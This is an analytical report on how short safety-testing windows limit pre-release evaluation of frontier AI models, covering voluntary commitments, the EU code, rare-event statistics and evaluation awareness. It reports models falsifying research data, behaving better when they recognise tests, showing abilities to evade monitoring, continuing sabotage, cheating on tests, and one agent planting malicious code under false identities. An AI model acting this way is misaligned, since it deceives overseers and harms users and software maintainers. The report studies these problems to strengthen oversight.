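Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said both problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. This also makes the public record less reliable, since evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to complain mildly or anonymously. OpenAI has also required its evaluators to get approval for what they publish. When an evaluator says in a developer's own system card that it was short of time, the shortage was probably serious.

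Two evaluators said so about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the top danger level for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI writes that Apollo Research tested the model for three days but could send large numbers of requests on only two of them.

Apollo completed tens of thousands of test runs in that time. In one of six test settings, Astra helped with simulated research on AI welfare and had opportunities to falsify the data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), compared with 36 of 100 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a further 20,000 runs, Apollo told Astra what harm inaccurate data would do, and it falsified nothing.

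These results look excellent. Automation had made it possible to collect more of them in three days, but people still needed longer to interpret them. In about half of the samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting, its written reasoning mentioned that it was probably being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness of testing and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

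The British institute also reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis of whether people could catch Astra misbehaving by monitoring its reasoning and actions. It finished four simpler tests and found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not complete the tests involving long tasks, so it could not say how well Astra would evade monitoring in practice. The institute did have time to build a new test of whether Astra would attack outside software projects.

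In April, the institute had been unable to check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem, and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking-related attack they had verified. The case resembles the previous year's complaint about checkpoints, except that this time the institute could not properly test the fix itself.

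Anthropic's refusal to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 is harder to classify. People familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that it caused concern in the British government, but the decision may have had little to do with a launch date. Ticong notes that, a few weeks before the refusal, the institute had reported unauthorised actions by AI models during its hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented false identities to get it accepted. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. Afterwards, Anthropic paused some of its outside hacking evaluations and tightened its controls.

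If that is why the institute was left out, Anthropic was responding to a danger in the testing itself, and more time before the launch might not have helped. Neither side has said whether the institute will get to test the model later.

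## Did any rule say how long testing had to last?

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in early 2025, none of the rules that applied to it set a minimum testing time, so it had no such minimum to violate. The first figure in days appeared in July 2025 in a European code of practice, but only as an example of enough time. Developers did have to follow other rules, some of which specified which risks to test for or which version of a model to test, and a company that rushed its testing could break those.

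### Promises to governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The companies promised internal and external red teaming for all major releases of new models within the commitments' scope, as set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Testers were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.

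The commitments therefore specified what companies had to test, but not for how long. A company could have spent an afternoon on each subject and technically kept its promise, although it would have been hard to call this the "robust" red teaming that the companies agreed was essential. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model but set no deadline, so OpenAI didn't miss one when it published GPT-4o's system card almost three months after the launch.

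The commitments on particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Each company judges for itself whether a new model meets that description. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson explained the company's policy by citing a 2023 OpenAI statement with the same limit. But the newsletter Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing a safety report that called the tool a frontier model.

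Nobody had the job of enforcing any of this. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The next set of commitments came on 21 May 2024, eight days after GPT-4o's launch, at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

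The signatories promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it. They also promised to define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. They were to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They promised "sufficient resources" for this work, which could reasonably include time, but each company decides how much is sufficient.

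Both sets of commitments made it awkward for a company to release a model with no safety testing, but neither gave a tester who had one week any basis for demanding two. The Seoul signatories did agree to publish their own safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, and these could be more specific.

### What OpenAI promised to test

By December 2025, twelve companies had published such frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, covered when or how often the company would test its models. But a promise to test before every release, or every few months, doesn't specify how long the test should last.

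OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, a beta version from December 2023, set no minimum time either, but it did contain an unusually demanding promise about which versions of a model OpenAI would test. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, examined this promise in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*.

Adler's argument is about fine-tuned versions, copies of a model that the developer trains further on one dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon. Testing these versions is meant to show how dangerous somebody could make the model. Adler thinks a developer that tests only the ordinary version will underestimate the worst case. OpenAI was the only company that had promised to test fine-tuned versions, and Adler called its vision "truly laudable". But when he reviewed OpenAI's public reports, he found limited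 evidence that it had kept the promise.

One reader objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist when the company releases it, because people later build better software around it. Adler agreed that this was generally true, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and seem not to test even those.

Adler worked from published reports, so OpenAI may have run tests that it never described. But the people who spoke to the *Financial Times* in April 2025 made much the same complaint. The report on GPT-4o is also consistent with that complaint. OpenAI ran the biological tests on a version of the model trained not to refuse requests. Such training makes the model answer but doesn't make it better at biology, so OpenAI did less than it had promised.

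Of all the promises in force before mid-2025, OpenAI seems to have broken this one most clearly. A short testing window makes such a test easy to drop, because the extra training has to come before the test can start. However, nobody has shown that time was the reason. OpenAI may have left the work out because it was expensive, or because staff thought it unnecessary.

OpenAI then published a new version of the framework on 15 April 2025, one day before it released o3. This version no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, as Adler pointed out to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Testers had therefore done most of their work on o3 while the old promise still applied.

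Adler was pleased that OpenAI had updated the framework, and thought removing a commitment was better than leaving it in place and not following it. But he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" and wanted it to be clearer about what it had dropped. His criticism seems fair. A company can have good reasons to change a testing rule, but outsiders cannot weigh them if they have to discover the change by comparing two documents.

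The new version also has a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn quote the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took this to mean that none of OpenAI's safety promises was "carved in stone". A company that relaxed a requirement under such a clause would not be breaking its framework, even if it did so only to keep up with a rival.

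Some staff may not have known what the rules were. A former employee told Obsolete that the company kept details of its safety procedures in separate parts of the organization, and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised". A violation is deliberate, so a tester who breaks a promise they have never heard of has not committed a violation. Someone who made the promise and then approved the test plan could have, because they knew what had been promised.

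### Anthropic's late tests

The one case in which a leading developer has admitted missing a date for safety tests arose under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023. Anthropic disclosed in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it had not met "the full letter" of the policy's requirements in a few instances, including "completing a set of evaluations three days later than scheduled".

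The testers took more time than the policy allowed, rather than cutting the test short. Anthropic said they used the three extra days to improve the evaluations. It also admitted that its process for recording changes to provisional tests had been unclear. In some evaluations, the model might have performed slightly better with standard techniques, such as having it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed no more than minimal risk to the safety of its models. That is the company's own judgment, but it disclosed the lapses voluntarily.

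Anthropic's original policy required a comprehensive assessment for every three months of improvements made after a model's main training. In October 2024, Anthropic extended this to six months. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods, so a safety rule had itself created time pressure. Anyone who writes a rule about testing time could make the same mistake if they set how often people must test without checking that they have time to test well.

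Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, sets no minimum testing time. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and when it sends one for outside review, it asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. That time limit applies to reviewing the report, not to testing the models. The policy guarantees outside review only in some circumstances, such as when a report on a model capable of automating AI research has significant redactions.

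The policy also lets Anthropic depart from the safeguards described in its risk reports, as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy deviations. The company commissions an outside check of its main procedures about once a year, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. These arrangements are stronger than a bare promise, but neither an auditor nor an employee could use the policy to show that a test was too short, because it doesn't specify how long tests should last.

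Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from May 2024. It is based on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. METR lists version 3.0 among the frameworks with rules on when to test and when to halt a release, but that version too sets no minimum testing time.

### Twenty business days

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but doesn't specify how many days the evaluations must last. In July 2025, 13 independent experts completed a code of practice to help companies comply, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

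The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires developers who sign it to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. An appendix to the chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate length for most systemic risks and testing methods. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or hacking, or people losing control of a model.

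Twenty business days is four weeks, and few of the outside testing windows disclosed since 2024 were close to that long. METR had three weeks, or 15 business days, with GPT-5, and most other windows lasted ten business days or fewer.

But the comparison is loose, because the 20 days include preparation and analysis, and the appendix does not require evaluators to have the finished model throughout. OpenAI's dry runs before GPT-4o arrived, for instance, would presumably have counted. A team that already has a working test might also justify a shorter time. The 20 days are also only an example. A signatory has to provide appropriate time, and 20 days is what the drafters think this usually means.

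The duty applies to outside evaluators as well as the developer's own teams, and signatories normally have to use both. Samwald and colleagues allow several exceptions:

- Developers also run lighter checks during a model's development, such as automated tests, and these need not meet the standard.
- Before each release, the developer must complete a full assessment, but it need not repeat earlier work that still applies.
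- It can do without outside evaluators if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that add no material risk, and its developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It can also go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

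The exception for similar models could cover a minor update, but a company would find it hard to use for a model it advertises as its most capable.

The code also includes something like the promise that OpenAI dropped three months earlier. Evaluators must try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and Samwald and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques for doing this. They also want evaluators to have enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them. So a tester who has 20 days but shares one slow connection with several other groups would still have grounds for complaint.

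Signing the code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta does not appear on the list. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act but can use other means to show that it complies. Samwald and colleagues write that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

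The rules behind the code began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them a year later for new models but must wait until August 2027 for models already on the market, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. A further regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the Commission evaluates models, appoints independent experts and runs proceedings that may end in a fine, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) explains. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

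So since August 2026, a signatory that gives its evaluators five days has taken a legal risk, but has not automatically broken the law. It would have to persuade the Commission that five days were appropriate for that test. Some basic terms are still unsettled. In June 2026, the Commission was asking experts how independent and qualified outside evaluators need to be (*Call for participants*, 2026).

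Evaluators have arrived at the same number. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, announced its 2025 standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, at a launch event presented by the research lab Transluce (*AI Evaluator Forum*). *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the standard as saying that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for evaluations of substantially new systems. This professional guidance does not bind developers, but it suggests that evaluators find the European code's figure realistic, although they and the code's drafters may have influenced each other.

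### State laws and access for governments

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to "write, implement, comply with" it, as quoted by METR. The law does not set a length for testing, but a developer that promised a test in its framework and then skipped it to meet a launch date could be breaking the law.

If California's Senate Bill 53 had applied in 2024, Adler's complaint about fine-tuned versions would have been a legal matter as well as an embarrassing one. But a company can also avoid trouble by promising less or by choosing which document counts under the law. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its policy that it deals with the bill in a separate compliance framework, so departing from the policy would not necessarily break Californian law.

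New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols without setting a minimum testing time. It takes effect in January 2027, after all the cases reported so far.

The US federal government has concentrated on getting access to models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The 30 days is a maximum rather than a required testing period, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would still be within the limit.

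Access also doesn't oblige officials to run any particular test, or the company to wait for their results. It guarantees nothing to the company's own testers or to groups such as METR. They might benefit indirectly, because a company with a nearly finished model ready a month early could let them test it in the meantime. It is unknown whether the framework requires anything of this kind. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release details.

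At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised.

### Which rules applied to which case

The table below matches the reported cases to the main rules in force at the time. "Duration" means that a rule specified a number of days. "Required test" means that the developer had promised a specific test and may not have run it. "General promise" means that the developer had promised testing without saying how much. For OpenAI's models up to o3, the required test is always a test of fine-tuned versions of the model.

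The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The table leaves them out from August 2025, when the European rules began to apply, although they arguably continue in the United States.

Only the last two rows date from after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. In both, the outside evaluators had well under 20 business days. This alone doesn't prove a breach, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have relied on other evaluators to satisfy the code, or could argue that narrower tests needed less time. METR, for example, had ten days with Mythos 5.1, but it also had extensive results supplied by Anthropic. OpenAI would find it harder to defend Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra as enough, since Apollo said that a lack of time limited its results.

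| Case | Date | Main rules in force | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: one week for the final catastrophic-risk tests | May 2024 | White House; OpenAI's 2023 framework | Required test; general promise on time |
| o1-preview: six days for METR | September 2024 | White House; Seoul; OpenAI's 2023 framework | Required test; general promise on time |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: about one week for METR | February 2025 | White House; Seoul; Anthropic's policy | General promise |
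| GPT-4.5: seven days for METR | February 2025 | White House; Seoul; OpenAI's 2023 framework | Required test; general promise on time |
| o3: less than a week for some testers | April 2025 | White House; Seoul; OpenAI's 2023 framework, replaced the day before release | Required test until 15 April; general promise on time |
| GPT-5: three weeks for METR | August 2025 | Seoul; OpenAI's 2025 framework; EU code, not yet enforceable | Duration, as an example |
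| Claude Sonnet 4.5: less than a week each for two evaluators | September 2025 | Seoul; Anthropic's policy; EU code, not yet enforceable | Duration, as an example |
| Claude Opus 4.6: three working days for the British institute | February 2026 | Seoul; Anthropic's policy; EU code, not yet enforceable; California's law | Duration, as an example |
| GPT-5.5: eight days for SecureBio | April 2026 | Seoul; OpenAI's 2025 framework; EU code, not yet enforceable; California's law | Duration, as an example |
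| Unnamed models: "days instead of weeks" for some testers | July 2026 | Depends on the developer | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.1: ten working days for METR, none for the British institute | September 2026 | Seoul; Anthropic's policy; EU code, enforceable; California's law; US order on access | Duration, as an example; general promise on the institute's access |
| GPT-6 Astra: three days for Apollo Research | September 2026 | Seoul; OpenAI's framework; EU code, enforceable; California's law; US order on access | Duration, as an example |

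## What can a shorter test miss?

The benefit of giving testers 20 business days instead of three depends on the evidence they want. Some evidence takes mainly computing power, which a large company can concentrate into a weekend. Other evidence takes longer because people have to try things, notice something odd and try again. Some questions would remain open even after a year of the same tests.

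### Scores that rise with effort

A score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and how far it rises with more effort varies greatly between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI use far more tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than usual and submit further answers after the first. On very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million lifted scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though there were only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. On expert questions from many fields, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million also added about 12 points. But on a test of medical conversations, a limit more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing.

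In half of the runs, the models learned whether each answer was right. This feedback nearly doubled the gain on the expert questions, from about 8 points to 15. A hacker gets this kind of feedback all the time, because a program either breaks in or doesn't.

A tight token limit seems to understate models' abilities most in hacking tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a hacking task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task in that set would take a person 12 hours, AISI notes elsewhere, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation. Newer models also gained more from a larger limit than older ones, so a tester who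 keeps the old limit to save time will underestimate new models by more than old ones.

A higher token limit doesn't have to add days to testing. In the tests behind AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testers need many tasks and several attempts at each, which raises the total cost, but a developer can run the attempts at the same time. Outside groups that share one connection with a cap on requests, as some testers described to Axios, may have to choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. Short attempts would have missed the roughly 8 per cent of AISI's tasks that models solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

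Extra days of testing matter more when people have to improve the set-up. On one automated test, Anthropic got more than twice the usual performance from Claude Opus 4.6 by giving it an experimental scaffold. But on a set of programming problems, a prompt urging the model to be thorough raised its score only from 80.8 to 81.4 per cent. METR has also had mixed results. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, the speaker said that a little tailoring made a very big difference, but that some models already did well without it. Testers can't know how much a better set-up will help a model until they try one.

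A rushed test is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. After six days with o1-preview, for example, METR reported that the model did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. More testing may not matter for a model that falls far short of a danger level, as GPT-4o did at hacking, but it could change the rating of a model close to that level.

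### A behaviour that occurs once in 20,000 runs

Time also matters for things that a model does only occasionally. Suppose it does something harmful once in every 20,000 runs on average, and testers manage 1,000 runs a day. If p is the probability of the behaviour in a single run and n is the number of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The part in brackets is the chance that the behaviour does not appear in one run, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that it does not appear in any of the n runs. Here p is 1/20,000. The chance of seeing the behaviour is 22 per cent in five days of testing and 63 per cent in twenty, so even a twenty-day test would miss it more than a third of the time.

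If testers don't see a behaviour in n runs, they still can't conclude that its rate is zero. By statisticians' rule of three, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, because a behaviour that common would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in the test. The 3/n figure is an approximate solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the true rate.

| Days of testing | Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour | Highest plausible rate if nothing appears |
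|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 1 in 333 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 14% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 22% | 1 in 1,667 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 39% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 63% | 1 in 6,667 |
| 60 | 60,000 | 95% | 1 in 20,000 |

After five clean days, then, the testers could not rule out a behaviour twelve times as common as this one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in 20,000 runs would turn up about 50 times in a million comparable runs. That hardly matters if the behaviour is a rude reply, but a single set of usable instructions for a weapon might be enough to cause serious harm.

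The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the tests resemble real use. It also treats every prompt as equally risky, whereas Jones and colleagues found that a few prompts often carry most of the risk. If each prompt has its own probability, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and one high-risk prompt can account for most of the result. A skilled red teamer who looks for such prompts may find the behaviour much sooner than the table suggests, while testers who use only low-risk prompts may never find it.

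A test's length in days is also only a proxy for its number of runs. A team that managed 10,000 runs a day would have a 92 per cent chance of catching the behaviour within five days. Apollo completed tens of thousands of runs with GPT-6 Astra in three. Automation can therefore replace time here, up to a point. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), running the model repeatedly takes too much computing power once probabilities fall to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

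Jones and colleagues propose forecasting such behaviour instead of waiting for it. A model may occasionally comply with a prompt it nearly always refuses, so they estimate each prompt's probability of success, even if it has failed so far. They then fit a line through the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extend it to predict how the highest probabilities would grow with more prompts.

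The researchers tried this with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure, which is useful for a team short of time. But across their tests of the single riskiest prompt, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, and underestimating the risk is the dangerous error. Both sets of prompts also came from the same generator, and real users' prompts will be less predictable.

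### Work that needs people

Trials with human participants are much harder to speed up. Developers can recruit before the final model is ready, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, but they can't make participants work much faster. Using fewer people is also risky. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a trial may find no effect only because it was too small.

The Forum suggests running these trials periodically and applying the results to similar models, instead of repeating them for every release. This is sensible if automated tests can show that two models are similar enough, but they may not always do so. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on a range of automated biology tests, yet in Anthropic's trial with experts, the participants who used Opus 4.6 did slightly worse, though the difference may have been chance.

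Testers also need time to find and fix problems with their tests. Anthropic corrected some of Opus 4.6's scores a month after its release, when a better check for cheating found 11 more cases in one search test where the model had reached answers in unintended ways. The score fell by only a quarter of a percentage point, but a fault can matter more than that. AISI once accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve, and the model being tested tried so persistently to cheat that it triggered a security alert. A less persistent model would presumably have scored zero without triggering an alert, and a team in a hurry might have accepted that score as a measure of the model's ability.

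If the fault is in the model or its safeguards, the developer has to fix it and the testers have to repeat their tests, because the fix may not work or may break something else. AISI never got to retest GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Anthropic relied extensively on Opus 4.6, the model under test, to debug the software used to test it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company acknowledges that a model with hidden goals could use such work to influence the tests meant to expose it. It did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce such goals and had found no evidence of them.

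The second reason is partly circular, since some of that evidence presumably came from tests the model had helped to repair. Anthropic also warned that teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A longer test could directly reduce this problem by giving staff time to read the code.

### Finding the right test

A short test can also miss something common if nobody has yet thought of the test that would reveal it. This may have happened with GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* repeats a claim that GPT-4's testers discovered dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. The claim comes from one anonymous person, who didn't describe the capabilities or how the testers found them. Perhaps the testers were fitting the work around other jobs and could have done it in two weeks working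 full-time. Or perhaps nobody had thought of the right test until then, in which case more computing power would not have helped much.

AISI's tests for sabotage are better documented. In February 2026, it spent three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage research on AI safety, and found no instance of it. It later tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. AISI reported that Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time and the newer Mythos Preview 7 per cent. At a 3 per cent rate, the formula above gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance in 100 runs. Three days was therefore enough time to detect this behaviour, but AISI would have needed a different kind of test. Continuing sabotage is arguably less alarming than starting it, and none of the models started it unprompted.

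Anthropic found something similar when testing computer use. In a small pilot, its automated testers gave Opus 4.6 access to a simulated desktop with ordinary office programs. In one case, they got the model to fill a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Some kinds of misuse in the pilot were much rarer or absent in text-only tests. Opus 4.5 did about as badly, so the public had presumably been using a model with this weakness since the previous November.

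Existing tests also become too easy as models improve. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every problem in a standard set of hacking puzzles that Anthropic uses, and Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its current hacking tests to track progress. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came close to 100 per cent on the longest tasks in AISI's set. Developers can now run such tests very quickly, but they learn little from another near-perfect score.

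Someone has to read individual test results, because a model that occasionally does something terrible can get the same average score as one that often does something trivial. Anthropic put Opus 4.6 through about 2,400 automated investigations, had another model score each one, and averaged the scores. When staff read the transcripts with high scores for misuse, they found rare cases in which Opus 4.6 had given significant help with making explosives or illegal drugs after a request in scientific language. These cases did not lead Anthropic to hold back the release, but the averages alone would not have revealed them.

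### What can be done before the final version

A short final test is easier to defend if much of the testing was done earlier. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training, including some without safeguards. Some versions scored higher on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy tests, so the company used the highest score any version had reached in its overall assessment of dangerous abilities. Testing during training gives some protection against a late surprise. The varying scores also show that versions of the same model can differ in ways that matter for safety.

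Some developers are exploring whether they can test an earlier version thoroughly and then use automated measurements to confirm that the launch version is close enough. The Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. They might have worked for Opus 4.6, since AISI tested an early version and later found that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final one.

Automation can also do some of the follow-up. Anthropic launched twenty automated investigators at once, pooled their findings, had a model suggest twenty new lines of enquiry, and launched another twenty investigators. It repeated this about fifty times. The investigations showed that Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for help making controlled drugs, but occasionally complied when the same request used molecular formulas. Human testers would have needed far longer for about a thousand investigations, though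 they might also have had ideas that the automated investigations missed.

Critics of the short testing windows don't necessarily think they led to a bad release. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that outside testers get only days and that Claude models do so much of the evaluating. The writer would still probably have been comfortable with releasing Opus 4.6 after proper testing, but was "not entirely sure".

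### Models that recognise tests

The calculations above do not hold if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Apollo worried GPT-6 Astra might. In that case, more runs only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves under test.

Apollo had already run into this problem with Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model frequently remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model.

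The shortage of time mattered because Apollo needed to invent better tests. Another week of the same ones would have been nearly useless. Apollo also declined to give a verdict, which kept Anthropic from presenting a few days of testing without bad results as reassurance.

Counting such remarks can also be misleading, because a model can get better at recognising tests while mentioning them less. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent for Opus 4.5. But when AISI asked it to pick out which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5.

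Recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. When Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals linked to this awareness in Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from its operator, with limited effects on other tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes this result and agrees with Anthropic that recognition was not yet distorting the company's evaluations much.

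Anthropic could run that experiment because it can inspect and alter its own model's internals. Outside testers usually can't, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need this kind of access to deal with models recognizing tests, especially when a model doesn't say it has done so. More time without that access wouldn't solve the problem. But testers would also need time to use the access, so a developer that gave them three days with it might not get much more from them than Apollo could offer on Opus 4.6.

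## Was the shortening a violation, a trade-off or an error?

Of the four best-documented cases, the closest to a situational violation is one in which testers took longer than a rule allowed. Where testers had too little time, no rule set a minimum, so those who worked to the deadline had little to violate. The executives who set the deadlines mostly made trade-offs, and they differed in how much they told the public. Testers and executives therefore need separate verdicts, even for the same shortened test.

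### Five questions

The shortening was a violation only if it broke a rule. In *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, a review of 254 publications, Gill counts only intentional breaches of an explicit policy or regulation as rule breaking. He excludes rules that nobody enforces, which the sociologist Alvin Gouldner called "mock rules".

Nobody enforced OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, so under Gill's definition the company may not have broken a rule when it left those tests out. The definition works for employees who ignore a trivial office notice, but it works badly for a published safety promise, because a company could escape any charge of rule breaking by never enforcing what it had promised. HSE, by contrast, counts breaking a rule that a whole workforce ignores as a routine violation.

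The departure also has to be deliberate, so someone who has never heard of a procedure can't violate it. Such ignorance is common. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason lists it among the explanations petrochemical workers gave for not following formal procedures.

The next question is what made the rule hard to keep, and who was responsible for that. For *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, Mascini (2005) followed the shifts at a Dutch coke factory for a month, then surveyed 104 employees and interviewed 69. Some workers broke rules to save themselves trouble, and he blames them for it. Others broke rules because a superior wanted to keep production going. One operator refused to be lowered by crane into a large tank in a scaffold container. His supervisor went down in it himself, and afterwards kept reminding the operator that it had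 turned out all right. Mascini concludes that the more obstacles people face in following a rule, the less anyone can blame them for breaking it.

Managers create many of these obstacles. Reason describes a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, in which four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in rule breaking. One was how well the work was planned. A rival model based on supervision and punishment accounted for 20 per cent, and adding it to the four factors raised the total to only 67 per cent.

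A decision counts as an open trade-off only if the person making it has the authority to do so and no binding rule forbids it. That person must also know roughly what they are giving up, which usually means that the testers have told them. Finally, they must tell the people who will bear the risk, early enough for those people to act on it. Customers who learn of a shortened test on launch day can decide to wait, but if they first read about it in a newspaper two months later, they have probably used the model already.

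An error requires the developer to hold a false belief, either about whether the model is safe or about whether the tests were good enough to show it. A model may turn out to be harmless even though its developer had no good reason to think so.

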